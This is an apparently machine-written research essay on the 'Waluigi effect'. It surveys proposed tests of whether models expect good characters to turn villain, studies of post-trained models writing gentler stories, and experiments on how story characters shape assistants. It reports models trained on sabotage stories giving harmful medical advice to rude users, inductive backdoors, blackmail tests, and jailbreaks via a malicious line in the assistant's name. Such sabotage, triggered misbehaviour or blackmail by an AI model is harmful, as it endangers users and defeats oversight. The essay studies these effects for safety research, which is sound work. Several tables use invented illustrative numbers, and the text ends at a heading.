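A test of calibration would begin with, say, 400 stories that feature a trusted character, all published after the model's training data ends so that it can't have memorised them. The researchers would cut each story at a point where the character could still become a villain, choosing the point only from the text before it. If they chose stories because a turn was coming, the real rate would be 100% and the test couldn't measure calibration. The model would then write 50 continuations of each opening, 20,000 in all. Judges would mark every continuation in which the character becomes a villain, without knowing which continuations were real.

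Suppose the trusted character turns in 20 of the 400 stories, or 5%. A model that writes a turn in 3,000 of its 20,000 continuations has a predicted rate of 15%, so it over-predicts heel turns by a factor of three. A model that writes only 200 turns in as many continuations has a rate of 1% and under-predicts them by a factor of five. With 400 stories, the real rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 3% and 8%, so both models would be clearly wrong. Narrowing that range would take more stories rather than more continuations.

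Predicting too many betrayals wouldn't by itself support the Waluigi argument, because a model might simply tend toward melodrama. The argument requires that a character's virtue make betrayal more likely. So half of the stories should have an unusually virtuous character and half an ordinary, decent one.

| Invented results | Turns, virtuous characters | Turns, ordinary characters | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
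| Real stories | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Melodramatic model | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Model that expects virtue to turn | 25% | 5% | 15% |

The two models have the same overall rate, but only the last behaves as Nardo predicts. The result for real stories also matters, because if virtuous characters in fiction turned five times as often as ordinary ones, a model with the last pattern would have learned a fact about fiction, and Nardo would be right about the books too.

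A model can get the overall rate of turns right and still predict individual turns poorly. If 5% of the characters in the real stories turn, a model that gave every character a 5% chance would match that rate without distinguishing the characters likely to turn from the rest. A better model might give 40 of 400 characters a 40% chance and the other 360 a chance of about 1%, which also averages about 5%. The researchers could tell these models apart by grouping the openings by the model's prediction and counting the real turns in each group. If about 16 of the 40 characters turned, the model would have learned something about what precedes a turn.

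A difference in length between the real and generated continuations could easily distort the comparison. If a real story has 2,000 words left and the model writes only 500, the model has less room for a turn. If turns are spread evenly, a perfectly calibrated model would then produce them in about 1.3% of its continuations and seem to under-predict them fourfold. The judges should therefore read the same number of words from each continuation.

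Errors in judging do less damage if the same judge marks both the real stories and the models' continuations. Suppose a judge catches 80% of turns and reports a turn in 10% of continuations that have none. It would report a rate of 13.5% for the real stories, although the true rate is 5%, and 20.5% for the first model, although the true rate is 15%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 7. If a researcher used this judge only on the model's continuations and took the real rate from somewhere else, a model that correctly wrote turns 5% of the time would appear to write them 13.5% of the time, which is far too often.

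No published study seems to have run this test, but some of the material for it already exists. Sui and colleagues report judging about 97,000 stops in roughly 2,050 stories, which means nearly ten million predicted endings. Most of the stories probably lack a suitable character, and the raised temperature would bias the rates. But another researcher could reuse the method at the neutral temperature setting and label the endings by what happens to the good characters in them. Each story took about three minutes of computing on a single high-end chip.

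### Base models and assistants

The studies of prediction and lookahead used chat models, while Liu and colleagues used base models, and the two kinds may predict different things. If models learn from stories to expect betrayal, the effect should be clearest in a base model. Post-training could weaken it, just as preference training made OLMo worse at playing immoral characters in tests by Jun and colleagues. A chat model might therefore predict too few turns to villainy in other people's stories because it has learned not to write them. It may also end its own stories sooner, leaving less time for a character to turn.

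A base model given half a story may continue it with a reader's comment, an advertisement or the start of another story. Researchers would have to decide how to handle these continuations. Excluding them is reasonable only if they are about equally common after every kind of opening.

A model's judgments may also differ from what it writes. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much it favours predictable writing as a judge. Similarly, an assistant might rarely write a heel turn but still give a sensible probability for one when a researcher asks. The test should record both how often the model writes the turn and the probability it states, because only the first reflects what the model tends to produce when it continues a text.

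That paper's measure of predictability could compare base and post-trained models without generating any text. The researchers feed a story to a reader model one word fragment at a time and record the probability it gave to each fragment that came next. The surprise score is the average of −ln(probability), so a lower score means a more predictable text. They give the model the original writing prompt first, since otherwise the opening words look improbable only because the model has no information about the subject. Subtracting the base model's score from that of its post-trained version shows whether post-training has made the story more predictable.

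To apply this to heel turns, a researcher could write two short versions of a decisive scene, one in which a village doctor hands over the medicine she promised and one in which she keeps it to sell. The difference between the versions in total surprise, rather than average surprise, gives their relative odds. If the betrayal totals 2 more than the loyal version under the base model, the loyal version is e² ≈ 7 times as likely under that model. If it totals 4 more under the assistant, the loyal version is about 55 times as likely. The wording of a single scene could easily shift these totals, so the researcher would need many scenes and several wordings of each, and would also need to vary how virtuous the doctor is.

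## What models write when they tell a story

Chat models tend to write stories that are friendlier, tidier and more alike than the stories people write. The researchers who found this did not count evil twins or traitors, so their results are only indirect evidence about paired opposites, heel turns and concealed villains. The stories an assistant writes on request depend on its post-training as well as on the stories it learned from, and a comparison of the same model before and after post-training suggests that these two influences have opposite effects.

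### Friendlier company

In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) had four models each write about 250 science fiction stories. For each story, the model first wrote a one-sentence plot for each of ten chapters and a list of 19 characters, then wrote the chapters in order. The researchers compared these stories with human-written science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books.

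Software cut each story into about a hundred short passages and linked two characters whenever both names appeared in the same passage. A second program rated the tone of each passage. A link counted as +1 (friendly) if the pair's shared passages were positive on average and −1 (hostile) if they were negative. The average link value per story was −0.061 for the human stories and 0.659 for GPT-4o's, so about 47% of links were friendly in the human stories and 83% in GPT-4o's.

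| Writer | Linked pairs, out of all possible pairs | Friendly share of links | Hostile links per 100 possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 18% | 47% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 83% | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 62% | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38% | 66% | 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34% | 69% | 11 |

The last column is approximate because it combines the averages in the other two. Only GPT-4o appears to have written fewer hostile pairs than the human writers. The other three models linked so many more characters that they wrote at least as many hostile pairs, even though a smaller share of their links was hostile. The software recognises only names, and Nonaka and Perry noticed that models often repeat a name where a person would write "he", so some of the extra links come from the method. Nonaka and Perry also left out stories with fewer than ten characters or very few links, which removed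 about a third of the human stories and almost none of the models'.

Hostile links also cluster less in the models' stories. In the human stories, two characters who are both at odds with a third are often at odds with each other, and the clustering score that measures this averages 0.395. In the models' stories it is between 0.07 and 0.21, while friendly links cluster about twice as much as in the human stories. Nonaka and Perry conclude that the models' stories lack drama. But a lone villain who opposes a united band of heroes would also produce this pattern, so every one of the models' stories could still have a villain.

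The program labels a link as friendly or hostile by the mood of the scenes that two characters share, which is a poor guide to whether one of them is wicked. It would miss that Prince Hans is a villain, because he spends his early scenes in *Frozen* courting Anna and the program would probably record a friendship. It might also count two loyal friends trapped in a burning spaceship as enemies.

The four models date from 2024, but newer ones also seem to write mostly uncomplicated heroes. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 short stories in published books, then gave the prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash, itself one of the five, then answered 304 questions about every story. Protagonists were morally ambivalent in 59% of the human stories and 38% of the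 models' stories. The models' stories had no subplot 79% of the time, compared with 57% for the human stories.

A revelation that makes the reader reinterpret earlier scenes was one of the best signs that a human had written a story. Such a revelation may expose a concealed villain, but it may also show something else, such as that a stranger is somebody's father. If models write fewer of these revelations, they probably write fewer concealed villains too, unless an unusually large share of the revelations they do write are about villains.

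### Mood, growth or a change of side

A heel turn is a change in a character, and model-written characters change more than human-written ones. Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found this in *CASPER in the Machine* by comparing 200 recent stories from a Reddit forum for amateur writers with 4,400 stories that eight models wrote from matching prompts. A language model classified each protagonist on eight questions, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the protagonist is "dynamic", meaning they undergo noticeable development or transformation, or "static", meaning they keep the same outlook, behaviour and values.

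Most protagonists in both the models' and the human writers' stories were dynamic, but the share was higher in the models' stories. Most of the models' protagonists ended with their stories settled, whereas most of the human writers' were left with something important unresolved.

The definition of a dynamic character would cover a hero who turns villain as well as a miser who becomes generous or a shy boy who finds his courage, and Brei and colleagues did not record whether characters changed for better or worse. They suggest that the models tend to write characters whose emotions shift noticeably, such as one who starts sad and ends joyful, and they call this character growth. That is an interpretation, but a finding by Russell and colleagues supports it. In the stories they studied, 47% of the models' resolutions came through inner understanding or acceptance, compared with 27% of the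 human authors'.

So characters can change more and still have friendlier relationships. A daughter who learns to forgive her father changes, and their relationship improves as a result. If heel turns accounted for the extra change, relationships should tend to sour as the models' stories go on. A researcher could check this by building one network from the first third of each story and another from the last third. Nonaka and Perry suggest building networks at several points in a plot as future work, though for a different purpose.

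The study of character change provides little evidence about paired opposites, because it covers only protagonists and a paired opposite need not change. Brei and colleagues use Voldemort as their example of a static character.

### The same plot again

Models also repeat themselves. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by people and by ten models, all written from the same 44 prompts. The prompts came from another Reddit forum, where users post a premise and others reply with stories, and the human stories were replies of 200 to 300 words. The basic test is to pick which of two stories has a narrative more similar to that of a third. People judged 100 of these comparisons. For the large-scale results, GPT-5 summarized every story's themes, actions and outcomes, and software compared the summaries. This method agreed with the human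 judges 82% of the time.

For most models, when the same model wrote the reference story and one candidate, that candidate was the closer match 80% to 90% of the time. When a person wrote the reference, another person's story was closer to it than a model's only 30.8% of the time. D K and Hatzel describe the leading models as converging on a "mean" narrative that resembles many human stories moderately well but has little of their variety.

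This sameness could remove heel turns without any reluctance to write about evil. Suppose that a model's training data leads it to expect a heel turn after 5% of openings of some kind, and that post-training sharpens its preferences so that likely plots become likelier. A simple form of sharpening raises each probability to a power *k* and rescales:

new probability = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With *k* = 2, the 5% falls to about 0.3%, and a redemption that started at 5% would fall just as far. Reluctance to write about wickedness would instead reduce only heel turns, and might even increase redemptions. Counting both kinds of turn would therefore help to show why an assistant rarely writes heel turns.

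D K and Hatzel showed each model every story that it and the other models had already written and told it to write something as different as possible. The new stories were somewhat less alike, but they still resembled one another far more than they resembled human stories. Raising the sampling temperature made much difference for only one model, a version of OLMo that had been trained on sample conversations but had not yet had preference training.

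### Choosing a plot, and asking for a twist

A model might avoid certain plots because it writes them badly. To separate preference from skill, Jung, Choi and colleagues (*Style over Story*, 2025) had six commercial models choose story ingredients from a list without writing the story. The list had 200 one-sentence options, divided equally among events, characters, settings and style. The researchers varied the instructions and the order of the list over 8,820 runs.

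In the main version, models picked 20 options without seeing the labels. They chose style options 1.78 times as often as events, or about seven style options and four events in a typical selection. Among the events, they picked positive changes of direction, such as returning home in search of peace, about twice as often as they would have by choosing at random. This preference matches the friendliness of the written stories, and skill in writing prose can't explain it.

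None of the options involves a good character turning bad. The closest to a hidden villain is one in which a character discovers that a loved one has led a secret life, which need not be wicked. When the instructions stressed creativity, models picked 19% fewer events and 36% more settings, including surreal ones, than under the basic instructions.

Prompts can also ask directly for a twist or a traitor. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind writing tool of the same name, which has a Gemini model write down how each character presents themselves and what they are hiding, and plan surprises that force readers to revise their understanding. These instructions could easily lead to concealed villains, though a character may be hiding a debt or an illness. The developers tested many versions of the tool with writers, but the paper doesn't report how many characters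 turn out to be bad.

A villain written on request shows obedience more than expectation. A request for a twist that leaves the kind of twist open is more informative, because

P(betrayal) = P(twist) × P(betrayal | twist)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write a twist in 20% of their stories and make 20% of those twists betrayals, so betrayals appear in 4% of their stories. An assistant that writes twists in only 5% of its stories, but makes 60% of them betrayals, would produce betrayals in 3%. Counting only betrayals would make the two look nearly the same. Asking both for a story with a twist would show that the assistant's twists are betrayals three times as often as people's.

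### Before and after post-training

All the stories so far came from models that can follow instructions. D K and Hatzel also tried a base model, but left it out because its stories were incoherent and ignored the word limit. Base models only continue text, so giving them the opening of a real story works better.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the base model, and the same model after training on sample conversations, after preference training, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers used 3,023 *New Yorker* stories, 230 stories from writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing website. Each version continued every story five times from each of four places, between 40% and 90% of the way through. A classifier gave every sentence one emotional label, and the researchers grouped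 the labels into families. These are the shares of sentences in each family for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Who wrote the continuation | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| Model after all post-training | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

OLMo's base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the original authors, and the finished assistant wrote less than half as much. Li and colleagues think the excess probably comes from emotionally charged genres on the web. Somebody who read only the assistant's continuations would wrongly conclude that OLMo had learned to expect calm stories.

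The comparison between the base model and the next version is a little unfair, because the base model received only the story's opening while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it. Li and colleagues attribute that first step to the instruction and the training together. The later steps don't have this problem. Across five continuations of the same opening by the same model, variation in style was 83% of the base model's after training on sample conversations, but about 40% after preference training. D K and Hatzel found a similar drop in variety at that stage in a smaller OLMo, and Jun and colleagues found that preference training made a third version of OLMo worse at playing immoral characters. Preference training is probably the first place for developers to look if they want to know why models write fewer dark and odd stories.

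In three other model families, post-training also reduced the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in continuations of *New Yorker* stories. The share fell from 68% to 39% in Qwen2.5-32B, from 68% to 35% in a small Llama model, and from 55% to 33% in Gemma 3 12B. These assistants ended up only slightly below the original authors' share of 41%. OLMo's assistant fell to about 20%, well below the human level, and may be an extreme case. *New Yorker* stories are more emotional than the other two collections, where the original authors' shares were 23% and 26%.

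After all its post-training, OLMo wrote nearly the same mix of emotions whichever collection the opening came from. The human collections differed by up to 17.8 percentage points, but the model's continuations of them differed by only 3.3. Because the assistant responds so weakly to its opening, it is poorly suited to testing the Waluigi argument, which predicts that a virtuous character in the opening will change what follows. The effect might be present in the base model but almost undetectable in the assistant.

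*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the stylistic range of human writing, and that instruction training pushed GPT-3.5's fiction further from it.

### A weak expectation or a hidden one?

If assistants do write fewer evil opposites than human authors, the narrative prior that Cleo Nardo described might be weak, either because fiction doesn't contain it or because models never learned it from fiction. Or models might have learned it, and post-training hides it. The assistant's stories would look the same in either case, as these invented rates of heel turns show.

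| What the model learned | Real stories | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak an expectation | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| An accurate expectation | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| An exaggerated expectation | 5% | 15% | 1% |

These cases differ only in the base model's column. Li and colleagues' results for conflict resemble the bottom row, so it is risky to infer from an assistant's gentle stories that the expectation is weak. But a sentence labelled as conflict may describe two decent people arguing over a parking space, and their study did not test whether a virtuous character makes conflict more likely. Their method would still suit a test of heel turns, because every version of the model continues the same openings.

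The word "hides" is also ambiguous. Post-training may have changed what the model predicts everywhere, or only what it writes when someone addresses it as an assistant. Researchers could test this by giving the finished assistant the opening of a story, with no instruction or chat formatting. If heel turns returned to roughly the base model's rate, the expectation would have survived post-training and the chat format would be masking it. If they stayed rare, post-training would have weakened the expectation itself.

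Models may expect concealed villains and still write few of them because such characters are hard to plot. Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, argues that good plots need events that surprise readers and later seem inevitable, which are hard to write for a program that commits to each sentence before writing the next. A concealed villain needs this kind of plotting because the clues must come long before the exposure. An openly cruel enemy doesn't, and neither does a character who turns evil suddenly with little preparation. So if models write few concealed villains but many obvious ones, the difficulty of writing in sequence explains this better than reluctance to depict evil.

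That difficulty can't explain the difference between OLMo's base and assistant versions, which both write one fragment at a time, or the cheerful choices in *Style over Story*, where models only had to pick from a list. To measure how much the difficulty matters, researchers could give a model an outline that names the traitor and the chapter of the betrayal, then have readers judge whether the earlier chapters prepare for it. If a model plants good clues when it has the outline but rarely invents a traitor without one, it can write the pattern but usually doesn't choose it.

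## Whether story characters change how an assistant behaves

Post-trained models tend to write gentle stories, but the Waluigi argument is about how the assistant itself behaves. Its last premise requires patterns from fiction to carry over into how a chatbot treats its users. Researchers can test this by training a model on stories and then talking to it about something else.

### Helpers who turn after an insult

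The most direct test is in *Story Imprinting*. The researchers had Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 model write short stories in which one person asks another for advice on an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In the benign stories, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person seeking help suddenly curses and insults the helper, who stays calm and friendly but from then on gives subtly harmful advice. The narration does not comment on the change, and all the characters are human.

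The researchers made three sets of 6,000 stories, containing 0, 100 or 2,000 sabotage stories, and trained copies of GPT-4.1 on each set. They then tested the copies in ordinary chats. Another model played a user with a problem that appeared in none of the stories, such as a tripping circuit breaker or an insulin dose. The user stayed polite in some conversations and insulted the assistant once in others. The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Kimi-K2.6. These are the shares of conversations with rude users in which the assistant gave harmful advice.

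| Training | GPT-4.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 6,000 stories, no sabotage | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 6,000 stories, 100 with sabotage | 16% | 18.6% |
| 6,000 stories, 2,000 with sabotage | at least 27.5% | 59.9% |

The GPT-4.1 copies trained on 100 sabotage stories never gave harmful advice to polite users. Each copy had 720 such conversations, so its true rate is probably below 0.4%. Kimi-K2.6's rate with polite users was low but not always zero.

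Some of the harmful advice may not have been sabotage. In Kimi-K2.6's transcripts from the control runs, the researchers found that the model had withdrawn safe advice after an insult, apparently because it took the insult as a rejection of the advice. They therefore ran another test with fixed messages. In one scenario, the user mentions a past allergic reaction to the painkiller naproxen, and later asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, which is related to naproxen, for a headache. The rude version opens with a rant about the assistant's dull writing, which has nothing to do with medicine.

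GPT-4.1 trained on 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the dangerous option to rude users in 8.4% to 64.4% of replies, depending on the scenario. Copies trained on only 100 stayed near zero. The 16% in the main test may therefore include cases where the model gave in to angry users, or the sabotage habit may have been too weak to show in a less familiar situation. Kimi-K2.6 trained on 100 sabotage stories recommended the dangerous options in 3.2% to 21.5% of replies, but in the painkiller scenario a copy trained on no sabotage did so in 12.6% of replies.

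The figure of 100 stories in 6,000 also makes the lesson look fainter than it was. Every story with an insult led to sabotage, and in no story did an insulted helper stay kind. In the training data,

P(sabotage | insult) = 100 / 100 = 1

so a model that had learned the pattern perfectly would sabotage every rude user. Fiction in general contains plenty of patient people. Adding 900 stories in which the insulted helper remains helpful would lower this probability to 10%, and researchers could then check whether the assistant's rate fell with it.

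The helper in the stories makes a heel turn, since nothing suggests bad intentions before the insult. GPT-4.1 learned this behavior from a few human characters and repeated it in technical and medical conversations. Once it began sabotaging, it continued for the rest of the conversation, much as Cleo Nardo said Bing stayed hostile after turning hostile. But each conversation had only five turns, and no helper in the stories relented.

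However, the model learned that insults turn helpers bad, whereas the Waluigi argument requires that virtue does. The polite conversations gave no sign of this, since the assistant stayed good in them. The stories were also synthetic and all alike, so the result shows that a model can learn to turn bad from stories, but not that ordinary fiction has taught it to.

### The characters an assistant takes after

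In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half with a helpful, polite adviser and half with a rival who had a contrasting trait, such as being dismissive. When told not to do something, the helpful adviser would start talking about bees and the rival about crows. Other runs swapped the animals in case one was easier to learn. Assistants do not normally bring up bees or crows when a user says "don't edit my draft", so the animal shows which character the assistant took after.

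The assistant behaved like the helpful adviser in about 50% of conversations and like the dismissive one in about 10%. The researchers tried four other rival characters, and the character more like the assistant had the stronger influence each time. The gap was smallest when the rival was a polite person seeking help, about 30% compared with 20%.

The assistant showed the dismissive character's habit about half as often as the polite help-seeker's. The dismissive character is rude and unhelpful where the assistant is polite and helpful, so a model with an evil opposite of its assistant readily available might be expected to take a good deal from that character. The assistant also took after the honest helper more often than another rival, a saboteur who seems helpful but gives subtly harmful advice, which makes him a concealed villain.

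When the researchers told the model to be dismissive, however, the dismissive character's animal became the more common one. The model had evidently learned both characters' habits and linked each to a type of person. This fits a modest version of the Waluigi claim, that anyone can bring out the opposite character by asking for it. But the experiment did not measure whether learning about helpful people made the dismissive character easier to bring out. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on the helpful characters alone and another on neutral stories, then see which becomes dismissive more readily under the same prompt.

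The preference for similar characters does not depend on post-training. The researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the same stories and used sample dialogues to make it speak as either a helpful or a dismissive character. In each role, the model mostly picked up the habits of the story characters who resembled that role. The effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with other text, as in real pre-training.

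Some of the similarities were not obvious. The researchers gave otherwise identical advisers a mug or a sweatshirt from either an elite university, such as Yale, or a less famous one, such as the University of Northern Iowa. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite advisers' habit 49.6% of the time and the other advisers' habit 21.7% of the time, though nobody had trained it to think of itself as a Yale graduate. Its opinions also shifted. When the elite characters argued for putting future generations first, its answers favoured that view 54.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the universities were assigned at random.

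The assistant can also pick up attitudes that a character hides. In one set of stories, an adviser gives good, friendly help with spreadsheets and never admits to any reluctance, but the narration hints at it, for instance by describing fingers that pause over the keys. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over one that involved comforting somebody in 16% of cases, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories whose advisers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. A novel about a courteous butler who secretly resents his employer might similarly pass on some of the resentment, though a dislike of spreadsheets is much milder than malice.

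In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not transfer their characters' habits to an AI assistant significantly better than stories about people did. Earlier work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, which *Story Imprinting* cites, suggests the same. In 2023 they estimated which pre-training documents most influenced particular replies. For a reply in which the assistant did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

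### The Terminator's two versions

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues obtained a result closer to the Waluigi claim. A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue triggers it. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns the link between cue and behaviour by generalising, without seeing the two together in the new training data. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent version of the Terminator, the killer robot from James Cameron's films, and a cue then brought out the murderous version.

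This looks like what Nardo described, since training towards a good character made its exact opposite available, but the Terminator is an unusual character. In the first film (1984) he travels back in time to murder Sarah Connor, and in the second (1991) an identical machine protects her son. Any model trained on text about the films has learned both versions and what distinguishes them. Training on the kind version leads the model to play the Terminator, and the cue determines which film's version it plays.

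If language models learn a general expectation that characters have opposites, it should also apply to characters without a famous evil version. Researchers could test this by training models on several characters, then giving each model a cue that points to a different story about the same character.

| Character in training | If the model only knows the films | If it expects opposites in general |
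|---|---|---|
| The benevolent Terminator | Murderous | Murderous |
| George Bailey from *It's a Wonderful Life* | Still generous | Cruel or greedy |
| A kind robot invented for the test | Still kind | Cruel |
| The Grinch while he is stealing presents | Kind | Kind |

The Terminator experiment gives the same result under both explanations, so it cannot show on its own which is correct. An experiment with the Grinch could not show this either, but a kind Grinch would show that the effect can shift behaviour towards good as easily as towards evil.

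*Story Imprinting* also reports that training a model on archaic names for birds moved it towards the manner of a person from the nineteenth century. This favours the explanation that models draw on learned knowledge of characters rather than on opposites, because old bird names have no obvious opposite and the model moved towards the sort of person who would have used them. The Terminator result is still a practical warning that a developer who tests only the kind version of a character may miss what else the model has learned about him.

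### Adding good and bad AIs to the training data

If models imitate the AIs they read about, changing what they read should change how they behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch on mixtures of text that differed only in what they included about AI. One mixture left out most text about AI. Others added millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a serious choice and acts either well or badly. These documents included news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

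To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues gave each model thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The table gives the share of bad choices on the questions that the synthetic documents covered. The last column shows results for the same models after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

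| Text about AI in pre-training | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only at the end | 74% | 43% |

Models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made better choices, even on textbook questions that the documents didn't cover, where bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. There was no sign that so many examples of good behavior made the models behave badly.

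The well-behaved documents also bear on Nardo's argument that naming a rule suggests a story in which somebody breaks it. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a bad action, explains what is wrong with it and declines. If naming the bad action were enough to encourage it, these documents should have done harm, but they worked much better than removing text about AI, which left the model with almost no examples of an AI in a difficult position. The character's response to the temptation seems to matter more than the mention of it.

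Surprisingly, the models in the fourth row, which were trained on text about badly behaved AIs throughout pre-training, behaved better after post-training than models that were not. This looks like a Waluigi effect in reverse, with exposure to bad conduct making good conduct easier to bring out. Tice and colleagues suggest a less dramatic explanation, based on *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). A model trained on a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which makes it easier to identify and suppress in post-training. However, bad examples added only at the end had the opposite effect. The researchers also trained each version only once, and they found no clear explanation for some of the changes during training.

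Fiction helped much less than the targeted documents about serious choices. Tice and colleagues rewrote 5,219 out-of-copyright works to include a good AI, such as a cheerful and steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. They also wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity with an unusual symbol for a name. The rewritten works average about 169,000 word fragments each, mostly about scenery, plot and other people, and their AIs rarely face dilemmas like those in the test. The poor result of these works is therefore weak evidence that the model expected the good AIs to turn traitor. The stories about the entity had some effect when the prompt told the model that it was that entity, which resembles the preference for similar characters in *Story Imprinting*.

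Fiction worked better in larger models. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about AIs that follow the company's written principles, then gave it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less in tests such as the blackmail scenario than a model trained without the stories, although none of the stories was about blackmail. In a larger experiment, a mixture of stories and documents about the principles reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

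Many of the later stories showed the character setting boundaries, coping with criticism and staying calm in ordinary difficult conversations, and described what went on in its mind. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological detail was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have been enough.

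If models had learned from fiction to expect good characters to turn bad, such stories should have been useless or harmful. But a few million fragments in which the AI stays good could also have weakened an expectation the models already had, because each one is evidence that kind AIs stay kind. The tests also measured the models' default behavior, whereas Nardo's claim is about how easily someone can bring out the opposite. A model could blackmail people less often and remain just as vulnerable to a user who asks for its evil twin.

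Chloe Li and colleagues took a related approach in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), but their synthetic documents discuss a model's specification (the developer's written account of how the model should behave), so their work provides little evidence about plots.

### Choosing a persona

Training on good and bad examples can change an assistant even if the model has no expectations about plots. The best-known account of this kind is Marks and colleagues' persona selection model. In this account, a model learns during pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

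On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(persona | example) ∝ P(persona) × P(example | persona)

In an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues, models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being an honest expert, 9% to it being careless and 1% to it being malicious. An honest expert slips a security hole into code 0.1% of the time, a careless one 10% and a malicious one 50%. After one example of insecure code, the probability of the malicious persona rises from 1% to about 34%, and after two to about 74%. The malicious persona becomes the most likely because it best explains the insecure code, which requires no story about a hero's downfall.

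By the same formula, good examples make the Waluigi effect less likely, because each piece of honest code lowers the probability that the model is playing a saboteur. Persona selection therefore predicts that an evil opposite will appear mainly after evidence of bad conduct. A user can supply that evidence in a jailbreak by writing one malicious line in the assistant's name.

The sabotage stories fit this account less well. As *Story Imprinting* points out, a third-person story about two humans is not direct evidence about the Assistant, and pre-training probably included no character like a helpful adviser who changes the subject to bees. The researchers propose that the model matches situations instead. If its internal state after an insult in a chat is similar enough to its state after an insult in a story, it produces the same behaviour, adapted to the conversation. The assistant still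 identifies as an AI while it sabotages the user. A Bayesian account could perhaps cover this if it allowed the model to assemble new personas as well as choose among existing ones.

### An opposite that comes from arithmetic

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive an opposite persona without any reference to fiction. They treat a model as a combination of personas, each with its own probabilities for what comes next. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the personas and β₁, β₂ and so on are their weights, which add up to 1, the whole model gives an outcome *o* the probability

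P(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × P₁(*o*)^β₁ × P₂(*o*)^β₂ × …

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising a persona's weight moves the model towards that persona's preferences.

Suppose a developer strengthens a kind persona, "Luigi", but also requires the model's output to stay close to what it was. Developers often do this by penalising changes, to protect the model's other abilities. Something must then cancel part of Luigi's influence. Lee and colleagues prove that if the personas similar to Luigi do not lose weight, a persona opposed to him must gain some.

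In an invented example, each unit of weight on Luigi changes the output by +1, on a milder version of him by +0.6, on an indifferent persona by 0 and on Waluigi by −0.5. The developer raises Luigi's weight by 0.10 and allows the output to change by no more than 0.04.

| What happens | Luigi | Milder Luigi | Indifferent | Waluigi | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waluigi compensates | +0.10 | 0 | −0.22 | +0.12 | 0.04 |
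| The milder Luigi gives way | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Nothing compensates | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The developer's limit rules out the case where nothing compensates, because the output moves too far. When Waluigi compensates, his weight rises by 0.12, even though the model as a whole becomes slightly kinder. But the model can also stay within the limit if a milder Luigi's weight falls instead, in which case Waluigi's does not rise. The theorem does not determine which of these will happen in training.

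The limit on change is also a strong assumption. Post-training has to turn a program that continues any text into an assistant, which usually changes the output a great deal. If the developer in the example allowed the output to change by 0.10, no compensation would be needed. Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have found such personas in any particular model.

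They also conclude that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing him reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening Luigi alone, for the same amount of change. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar result. They put an instruction to be ruthless before training examples in which the assistant behaved well anyway, and this reduced misbehaviour more than training without the instruction. The result agrees with the theorem, but a simpler explanation is that an assistant learns more from resisting a bad instruction than from behaving well without one.

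### Where the predictions differ

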